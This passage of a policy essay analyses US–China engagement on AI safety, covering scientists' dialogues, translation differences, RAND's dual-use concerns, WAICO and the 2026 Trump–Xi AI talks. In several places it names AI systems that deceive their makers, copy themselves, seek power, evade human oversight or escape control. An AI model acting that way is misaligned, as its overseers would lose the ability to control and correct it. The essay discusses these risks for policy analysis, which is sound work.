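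The Beijing statement contains no political-security language. The scientists didn't mention ideology, social stability or sovereignty, and the word "security" doesn't appear in the English text. A hawk might point to the registration scheme, because it would give governments "levers to stem distribution" of dangerous models, and China's internet regulator already uses such levers against political content. But the scheme depends on how powerful a model is, not on the political content of its output.

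In the Chinese versions, *anquan* could mean political security, including the survival of the Chinese Communist Party. The Venice statement says in Chinese that AI *anquan* is a global public good. Political security is an unlikely reading there, because it would mean that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had declared the Party's survival a benefit to all humanity. The Chinese heading of the Shanghai statement uses *duiqi* (对齐), the technical term for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

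Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and Chinese, and the versions differ in a few places. The statement warns that within a year "non-state actors" with few resources will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that used to require a state. The English footnote defines these actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend and are able to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as people acting without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and money.

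"Ideology" here probably just describes terrorists, though the word deserves attention in a Chinese text about *anquan*. The scientists don't ask anyone to protect an ideology. The phrase about authorisation may matter more. The English definition covers a private contractor who hacks for a government, because the contractor is a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese definition doesn't. That exclusion would suit any government that hires such contractors.

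Careless translation is at least as likely an explanation. The English version says trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A censor would have no reason to make that change. Elsewhere, the Chinese is less political than the English. The English warns of risks to "national security", which in Xi's doctrine includes political security, but the Chinese refers only to "national security systems".

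### How independent are the Chinese scientists?

The statements are good evidence of what the scientists were willing to sign but weaker evidence of what the Party thinks, and some critics doubt that the scientists' positions can be separated from the Party's. Michael Rosen's remark about foxes and henhouses, which he aimed at Bernie Sanders's Chinese guests, would apply equally to these dialogues.

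Thirteen of the 24 signatories in Beijing came from the Chinese side. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as well as the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Some Western signatories also have interests to protect (one works for Anthropic), but they can criticise their governments without much risk.

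In the week of the Bletchley summit, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the question of independence about the paper of 26 October. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, an article for Time (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), he noted that Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions and demands. He said he "wouldn't be surprised" if the paper's Chinese authors had cleared their plans with officials first.

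If Drexel was right about official approval, the paper is less useful as a sign of what Chinese scientists think privately, but more useful as a sign of what the government will tolerate, or even believes. Drexel thought the approval might mean officials were worried about advanced AI. The article also paraphrases him as saying that Beijing might benefit in other ways, "at the very least" by gaining time to work on its own AI.

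One test of the scientists' independence is whether they depart from their government's position. At Bletchley, China's vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, had defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits. The London statement says that testing and delay are particularly important for the most advanced open models, because nobody can recall them after release. By then Chinese officials had also warned about open models, so the departure was smaller than it would have been in 2023. The Beijing statement went further by making market access depend on an international audit, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese diplomats' insistence on sovereignty.

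Less encouragingly, neither the Beijing nor the London statement mentions the surveillance of citizens. The subject is outside the dialogues' purpose, and Western participants may have been happy to leave it out. Still, although Chinese scientists can evidently warn that AI threatens humanity, it's doubtful that they could safely sign a warning about how the police use it.

A scientists' statement can't do much by itself to buy China time. China gains time only if the Americans slow down, and Washington had tightened its chip controls nine days before Yao's paper appeared. Years of friendly meetings might make Americans more willing to accept limits on their own AI, but that effect would be slow and very hard to separate from other influences.

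Drexel also described a case in which good faith would be hard to tell from bad. If Chinese leaders decided that export controls had made it impossible to keep up, they might push for strict international safety rules to hold the Americans back. Such rules could still reduce the danger, whatever China's motives, if they also bound China and others could verify its compliance.

He was pessimistic about government talks for a different reason. American diplomats had told him that China "chronically subordinates" common problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its rivalry with the United States. The Geneva session six months later partly supported his view. In the same article Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even when they were on very bad terms. Trager isn't a neutral observer,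 since he later signed the Beijing red lines and his institute co-hosted the London meeting.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Even a completely independent scientist could take useful technology home from a meeting. In January 2025, RAND gave three examples of this problem, each involving a different mechanism.

One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can teach a model Party ideology as readily as support for freedom and equality. This is the weakest of the examples as an argument against talks, because Chinese labs already use the method and China's content rules give them a strong incentive to do it well.

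Evaluations are a bigger worry. Testers give a model hacking tasks and score the results to find out whether it can help someone break into computer networks. A developer who wanted a better hacking model could train it on the same tasks and reward higher scores. More realistic tests would be more useful for this training.

The last example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope it will let developers provide evidence that a system is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired changes to the basic components of AI systems that made the systems more efficient without making them safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to developers who are short of computing power, and American export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers short of it. An American who explained such a discovery to a Chinese colleague, even informally, could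 make those controls slightly less effective.

RAND compares such engagement to the United States sharing permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. These locks stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the United States wanted to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Sharing the technology helped an enemy, but a stolen Soviet missile would have endangered Americans too.

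Washington refused to give the locks to Pakistan. U.S. officials feared that tighter control over launches would make Pakistan's leaders feel able to keep their weapons closer to readiness. The locks would have made each weapon safer but might have raised the overall risk of nuclear war. RAND thinks safer AI could have the same effect in China, since an army or a power company will be more willing to rely on a system it trusts.

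Whether China is more like the Soviet Union or Pakistan depends on what limits its use of AI. Little seems to limit civilian use. The planners of the AI+ campaign set their adoption targets without waiting for safety research. Better safety methods would make civilian systems less dangerous and probably wouldn't speed up adoption by much. Military AI looks more like Pakistan's case. If Chinese commanders hesitate to use AI because it's unreliable, a method that made it somewhat more reliable could persuade them to deploy it too early, and RAND warns that such a system might spark a crisis.

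The analogy also makes AI safety look easier to share than it is. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but developers usually make an AI model safer by changing how they train it or how it works inside, and the same knowledge can make the model more capable. This makes it much harder to share safety techniques without also helping the recipient build more capable models.

Hawks who take the dual-use argument seriously also have to consider RAND's historical evidence that early contact helps later cooperation. American and Soviet experts had been in contact for years, which helped them cooperate on the locks. With China and Pakistan, the lack of earlier contact hindered sharing, even though circumstances tended to favour it. RAND concludes that some contact with Chinese experts now may be necessary for cooperation later, even if the two sides have little to agree on yet.

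### What to talk about

RAND proposes avoiding technical cooperation and instead discussing how organisations manage risk. Suitable subjects include red lines, how to run a safety institute, and incident reporting, which requires developers to tell regulators when something goes wrong. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while the United States was still discussing how to do it.

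Keeping quiet may only delay China, whose many excellent AI researchers will probably discover most of the same secrets sooner or later. RAND considers this objection and replies that a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to protect a new discovery about model design, but not to avoid discussing a reporting form.

The dialogues mostly pass RAND's test. RAND lists red lines among the safer subjects, and in London the scientists wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity for testing models, which doesn't require anyone to share tests. They also asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data and to publish the software for doing so. RAND doesn't mention that this technique is dual-use. It would work just as well for removing the Tiananmen Square massacre from training data, although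 Chinese companies hardly need Western scientists to suggest that.

A trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 came closer to RAND's boundary. Kelly, a retired FBI agent and former White House official, went with Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren to talk about loss of control. Kelly presented a way to spot early signs of it, based on methods intelligence agencies use to anticipate crises. Elmgren talked about ways to monitor AI systems, including interpretability research, which RAND gives as an example of risky knowledge. They were unlikely to give away secrets in their presentations at two conferences, but they also had private discussions with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly argues that if Americans stay away, others will write the rules without them.

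Another answer to the exploitation claim is that Americans can use the meetings to find out what China fears. The former officials Chow quoted valued government talks for this reason, and unofficial talks can serve the same purpose. Edelman thought it important to hear from Beijing that AI was moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up. Chinese participants were among those who told him they worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

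Matt Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz disagree over whether Chinese officials take such terrorism seriously. Edelman's account supports Gewirtz, who thought officials' assumptions might be changing. It isn't conclusive, because people who attend a dialogue on AI and security are more likely than most officials to worry about the subject, and they know what their American guests hope to hear.

### Hinton meets the Party secretary

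Critics of the dialogues also object that famous scientists lend Beijing credibility. They can point to the Shanghai dialogue, during which Hinton and other experts met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, on 24 July 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) shows Hinton and Chen together. Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and encouraged the experts to collaborate more closely through the World AI Conference, which was about to open there.

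A senior Party official got a photograph with a Nobel laureate and used the occasion to promote Shanghai. This gave the official status, which is a form of legitimation, and anyone who thinks Western scientists shouldn't do that for Chinese officials will object. It did little to legitimize the Party's idea of safety. The scientists had come with a statement about AI systems that deceive their makers. They asked for compulsory safety testing and for red lines that other countries could verify, neither of which supports censorship.

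Hass and Edelman defend Track 2 talks partly because the participants don't represent governments, but the separation from government isn't always clear. After their discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, the IDAIS scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. Those meetings gave the officials some prestige. They also let Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues do what they had gone to do, which was to warn people with power in China about losing control of AI.

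### Have the dialogues changed policy?

Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the dialogues, says in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. Zhang doesn't give an example. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) adds that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

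The dates support Zhang's case less than they first seem to. China's first AI safety framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, included warnings close to three of the red lines, on replication, power seeking and weapons. But in February 2024, shortly before that meeting, TC260, the committee that wrote the framework, had already told companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons. And in July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the United Nations gave the speech about a stop button that MIRI quotes.

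The dialogues therefore didn't introduce Chinese officials to the idea of losing control of AI. Yao or Zhang may have raised it with them earlier, within China, but they wouldn't have needed the foreign scientists to do so.

There would be better evidence that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy if Chinese rules later adopted a proposal made only in the dialogues, such as registering models by computing power or accepting an international audit. China still decides which AI services need a security assessment largely by whether they can influence or mobilise the public.

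Two developments in 2025 are more suggestive. Some of China's leading AI thinkers built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad on AI safety, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). On 26 July, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, the head of CAICT presented a new version of the voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies at a session that Hinton, Yao and Bengio attended. It added promises to guard against risks from frontier models and to strengthen international cooperation. Two of CAICT's staff had just signed the scientists' statement. Officials must have drafted the commitments before that week, though, so the overlap shows that the same people took part in both efforts, but not which effort influenced the other.

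Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, three months after the London meeting, contains his first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular, according to DigiChina. DigiChina's commentary also casts doubt on whether Chinese leaders mean the same thing by alignment as the international AI safety community. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to use a wider idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. If Xi had taken the concept from the scientists, one might expect him to use it more as they do.

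The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue seems to have had more direct influence, because it reportedly helped prepare the Geneva talks of May 2024. But Hass calls those talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", which casts doubt on the value of that help. After seven years of meetings, he describes progress in the dialogue as "very jagged", with long periods when nothing seems to happen.

The governments have since moved towards one of the subjects that RAND considered safe. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Only five months earlier, the scientists in London had asked leading AI countries to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats. But by then both governments had a strong reason to want such a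 system, with or without advice from scientists, because AI models could find flaws in every major operating system.

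## China's place in international AI bodies after Bletchley

After Bletchley, Western governments let China into some of their AI meetings and kept it out of others, and in 2026 China founded its own international organisation. This allows a rough comparison between what China did in those meetings and what it did outside them.

### Seoul and San Francisco

Britain and South Korea held the next AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. China stayed out of the leaders' online session but sent a representative to the ministers' meeting the following day. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement, but China did not.

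The statement was more precise than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers worried about models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also wanted to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe. A hawk could reasonably suspect that China signs general statements about safety but backs away from specific ones. But TC260, the Chinese standards committee, had warned companies about almost the same dangers three months earlier, so the list of risks probably wasn't the obstacle. Beijing may have disliked the thresholds, or the idea of signing a text prepared by two American allies.

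The Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government and was among the first 16 companies to make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Its chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing that March. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris.

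These promises were voluntary, but they had a deadline, so they test the compliance claim better than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Zhipu seems to have missed the deadline. In March 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, and Zhipu wasn't one of them. Neither was Mistral, a French company that had made the same promise, so this is weak evidence that Chinese companies are especially likely to break such promises. By then the US government had put Zhipu on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military. A company can do that and still worry about losing control of its models, but the listing made Zhipu an awkward example for advocates of closer contact.

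The United States did not invite China to the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, a few days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. The network's members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States, which hosted the meeting, and the European Union.

There were formal grounds for leaving China out of the network. It grew out of a document that leaders had adopted in Seoul without China, and China had no national AI safety institute to send. But Kenya was a member, and it hadn't adopted the document or set up an institute either. The network's work probably explains China's absence better. Its members wanted to compare methods of testing AI models, and RAND's researchers soon named evaluations as one of the riskier things to share with China. In a trial exercise, three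 of the institutes tested a Meta model that anyone could download, but a Chinese developer might still have learned something from the tests.

The British had also excluded China from their session on testing at Bletchley, but unlike the organizers in San Francisco, they gave its vice minister another meeting to attend.

### Paris

Less than three months later, Chinese institutions had a counterpart to the Western institutes, which became known in English as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented it around the Paris summit of February 2025. The timing suggests that its founders wanted foreign institutes to recognise it as a partner. Singer and colleagues call its emergence "a pivotal moment" for frontier AI governance in China, though they expect the association to face substantial difficulties at home and growing tension abroad.

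The association gave China a body that could talk to its foreign counterparts, which it had lacked in San Francisco. A hawk might still call the association a façade because it can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, but Britain's institute has no such power over British companies either.

At the summit, Vice President JD Vance gave the American speech. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, summarises its main message as that the United States wanted to win the AI race and believed safety worries were getting in the way. Vance also said, without naming China, that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, spy on people and spread propaganda. He told the other governments that partnering with such regimes never benefited a country in the long term and meant chaining it to "an authoritarian master". His examples were security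 cameras and 5G equipment, which such regimes subsidise and sell cheaply.

Truss had made the same argument about Huawei. Vance's version is stronger because he was talking about buying equipment, but it has little bearing on whether to discuss bioweapons with Chinese officials. Vance didn't make the claim about meaning, and it would have been hard for him to do so because he was dismissive of the Western idea of AI safety.

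Fifteen months after Bletchley, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris declaration on AI. The United States and Britain, the host of Bletchley, declined to sign, which Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance noted in a headline. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

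The Paris summit's statement is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the digital divide, and doesn't mention political security or loss of control. Catastrophic risk had almost disappeared from the summits, but France organised this one, so Chinese influence alone can't explain the change.

### China's own organisation

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang took a thirteen-point action plan for governing AI to Shanghai, along with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan's principles include respect for sovereignty and AI that is *anquan* and controllable. Its proposed safety measures include risk testing, sharing information about threats, and research to make models easier to interpret, but they don't single out loss of control.

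Xi's older Global AI Governance Initiative is more revealing. In it, Beijing wanted to keep AI under human control at all times and away from terrorists. It also opposed using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order". A Western government could readily accept the first two aims. The third is close to political security, because a government could apply it to a foreign chatbot that gives honest answers about how the country is run. An opinion article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) traces WAICO's principles to this initiative and puts non-interference at the core of the organization's mission. It also describes a toolkit for governments that would deal with disinformation and failures of autonomous systems together.

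Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found WAICO on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", the same three adjectives Chinese officials had used in Geneva. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks while promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. The purposes and functions he lists don't include loss of control or weapons of mass destruction, although Xi spoke about human control in Shanghai the day after the signing.

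WAICO's political vocabulary is mild but recognisably Chinese. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a body that respects "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity". "Civilizational diversity" is the more distinctive phrase because it is close to the language of Xi, who launched a Global Civilization Initiative in 2023. A government could use it to reject foreign criticism of how it treats its citizens. Neither phrase commits members to protecting any ideology from AI.

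WAICO isn't designed to restrain its members either. CCTV News reported that joining would not bring "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. That may reassure a government that wants cheap models and training, but WAICO, like Bletchley, will therefore give critics little chance to see whether China keeps a difficult promise.

Among the functions Magliveras lists, members are to align and coordinate their AI strategies, "governance rules and technical standards". This function deserves more attention from hawks because it is the most likely route for Chinese content rules to spread through WAICO, if they ever do. The voting rules don't give China control. The Council seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If WAICO had 38 members, 26 would be enough to meet and 18 could carry a decision.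 China might gain more influence through funding, since the agreement also allows contributions from companies, individuals and other governments, subject to the Council's approval.

### Who joined

The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). No major Western democracy has joined. Bob Seely had expected competition for "countries in the middle", and the results so far are mixed, since Brazil signed but India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

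Countries can join WAICO without choosing between China and the United States. Kenya is a member and also attended the safety institutes' meeting in San Francisco. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, Washington's initiative for securing supplies of chips and critical minerals. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* says the country needs technology from both powers and "a say in the rules".

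By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first of them to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it needed two more. WAICO had a headquarters city and stated aims, but it was still being set up.

### Are Chinese ideas spreading?

WAICO is the best evidence so far for the institutional version of the legitimacy claim. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression campaign group, argues that WAICO doesn't have to replace existing bodies to matter. He thinks it can bring officials together, train them and set standards until China's approach seems normal, and that members can then promote that approach in more influential forums. He objects to Serbia's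 membership in particular because, he says, a European state is "lending early legitimacy" to a body built to offer an alternative to rights-based rules.

China failed to get its pairing of development and security into the Bletchley Declaration, but the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional grouping led by China and Russia, has since adopted a text on AI that calls for "a balance between development and security" and for cooperation that respects sovereignty (Geopolitechs, *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, sponsored by China, that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions before taking them to the UN.

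That is the diplomatic influence hawks have warned about. It is harder to show that this influence is also spreading the Party's idea of safety. Governments that want to control what their citizens read rarely need to get the idea from China, and Basu himself attributes the worldwide growth in content controls mainly to domestic politics. If the Council told members to test chatbots for political loyalty, that would be strong evidence, but it hasn't started work.

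Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, doubts that WAICO's main use is writing norms. To her, it looks like a way to group together work China already does with individual countries, such as training and technical help. She thinks Chinese norms may spread through Chinese AI products instead. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also gets that model's behavior, perhaps including its refusal to discuss certain subjects. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) shows why a ministry might choose a Chinese model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close behind the best American models, costs much less to run, and can be downloaded and modified.

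Patrick Cronin and a colleague at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, also worry most about products. Cronin and Lai's *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* predicts that countries will come to depend on Chinese cloud services, models, surveillance systems and standards until leaving becomes very hard. They propose a rival American offer of chips, data centres, finance and training, which they compare to the Marshall Plan. They don't suggest that refusing to discuss AI risks with Beijing would help, and it's difficult to see how it could, since China set up WAICO without the West and its members joined for technology and influence.

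### Ambition or exclusion?

Supporters of engagement can read the same events as the consequence of leaving China out. The United States kept China out of the San Francisco meeting, Vance told other countries not to deal with it, and within eighteen months China had its own organisation, with a charter that barely covers the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

The dates don't fit this account well. Xi launched his initiative before the Bletchley summit opened, when China had already been invited, and Li proposed WAICO five months after China signed the Paris declaration. China's ambition therefore didn't come from being excluded, and it continued after China was included. The association that Chinese institutions formed for Paris is a better example of a response to exclusion, and it gave Western institutes a body they could work with.

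Leaving other countries out of Bletchley may have mattered more. Of the 37 countries SESEC lists as WAICO members, only four (China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) were at Bletchley. The other 33 had no part in the first international statement on catastrophic AI risk, whereas any state could join WAICO. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. No Western government had endorsed the initiative in that way.

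American policy made China's offer more attractive. Early in 2026 the Trump administration left several international bodies, including two that dealt with digital rights and cyber security. Its AI Action Plan covers diplomacy, but according to Basu it aims only to counter Chinese influence in governance bodies and has no agenda of its own. In May he wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Eight weeks later, twenty-nine of them and their partners did. Wong and Fedasiuk, who are hawks, had already urged Washington to take a larger part in governing AI.

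Both readings are partly right. China wanted an organisation that reflected its own ideas, as the hawks said, and the United States made it easier for China to recruit members. But keeping China out of Western meetings, as the hawks proposed, would have changed neither. WAICO's Council may admit non-members as observers, so a Western government could ask to attend and see whether WAICO is spreading censorship. It could also press for the safety testing that WAICO's charter leaves vague. Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models.

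### The Manchester Compact

Britain will get another chance to bring the two powers together when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's principles. Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). TC260 had raised the same danger in its framework ten weeks earlier.

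Britain wants to mediate between the United States and China, using the research of its AI Security Institute. Burnham admits that rules acceptable to both will not be easy to find, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an Economist report. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Enikos' Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations alongside Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Vance's speech in Paris suggests that Washington could be at least as hard to persuade as Beijing.

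Conservative China hawks had not publicly campaigned on the proposal in its first few days. They can't repeat Truss's 2023 demand that Britain withdraw China's invitation, because China is a member of the G20 and doesn't need one from Britain. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are also G20 members, and all four belong to WAICO. The claim that inclusion gives China legitimacy is weaker here, since China gains little new standing from a seat it already holds.

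The compliance claim matters more here than it did at Bletchley, because independent checks would require someone outside a Chinese company to examine its models and report the findings. That would make Truss's prediction testable, if the checks survive the negotiations before leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The word "independent" will need care in the Chinese text, because the outside bodies that verify companies' self-assessments under TC260's framework answer to the same government as the regulator.

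## The Trump-Xi talks on AI, 2026

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance treated worries about AI safety as holding America back. In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump agreed that the American and Chinese governments should hold talks on AI. Senator Jim Risch, a fellow Republican, had earlier accused Joe Biden of settling for "meaningless working groups" with China.

The main reason for the change was probably Claude Mythos, a model that can find unpatched flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, a month before the Beijing summit. Even an administration with no interest in chatbots' biases could worry that such a model might help a criminal gang break into a bank's or a power station's systems. Just before the summit, McGuire called modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created and wrote that their capability was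 doubling every four months.

Mythos gave Beijing a reason to talk as well. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use the model, according to a New York Times report mentioned by Semafor. Chinese officials therefore knew that an American company could find holes in software China depends on, and they couldn't examine the model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke for the administration on the talks, had insisted weeks earlier that the United States alone should set the global standard for AI. He could support a dialogue without retracting this. He told CNBC the talks would work out how to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", and he still called America the undisputed leader.

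### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May produced few major new deals, according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The agreement on AI was also thin. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leading AI powers needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. Guo didn't name a danger, whereas Bessent had named one and hadn't mentioned development.

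In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models, and the tensions caused by the race to build them, before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race, and they pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 other countries. American hawks similarly think Beijing wants talks because it is behind.

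The first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. On the 24th, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same negotiators had been working on tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. The spokesman didn't say what the AI dialogue had covered.

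The setting matters for the claim that China uses safety talks to get technology. In 2024 the Biden administration had a separate group for commercial complaints, so Chinese diplomats who brought up chips in Geneva could be accused of changing the subject. That accusation is much harder to make when officials have met to bargain over trade.

Xi's state visit followed. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and a statement from China's State Council have nearly identical wording on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the governments to contact each other about incidents.

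The American version calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The title is therefore not evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss machines smarter than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. The State Council's English text uses "AI" throughout.

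The two governments also differed slightly on the timing of the next exchange, and this turned out to matter more. The White House said it would happen "by November 2026" and the State Council said "in November 2026".

Neither text names a risk, so it is unclear from them whose idea of safety the governments had in mind. Neither mentions ideology, sovereignty or social stability. A few days later, Guo described the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese diplomats use the same formula for trade and drug enforcement, which counts against reading "respect" as a demand for deference to one-party rule, as a hawk might. Guo also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, as China had said in Geneva.

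### What each side wanted from November

On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a much more specific Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time was short and that the two countries planned to work on concrete problems in November.

The post suggests that the governments first agree on what makes an AI risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control. They would then set rules for which incidents to report, such as a model escaping, how quickly to report them, and what information to share. The post also proposes consequences for a side that fails to report. It recommends including AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with more governments taking part.

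This is state media, so it may describe what Beijing would like Americans to think it wants. Still, its example is a model that escapes human control, which is what Western researchers worry about. It mentions deepfakes once, as a threat to social trust. The request for consequences also fits poorly with critics' expectation that China will sign agreements and ignore them, though Beijing could safely ask for penalties if it thought Washington would refuse.

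Hawks might also worry about a remark by Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who said in the account that cooperation could be slow at the federal level and that California might go first. Washington can keep chips off the agenda of its talks with China, but it has less control over what a state legislator discusses.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri made a proposal similar to the one on pre-release testing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggesting that the governments turn next to what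 developers must do before they release a system.

Exchanging test methods carries the risk that RAND described, since a lab could use the tests for training. Bessent didn't say how much detail the Americans would share. Explaining how to decide when a model is too dangerous to release would give away little, but the test tasks themselves would be very useful to a Chinese lab.

### Shenzhen

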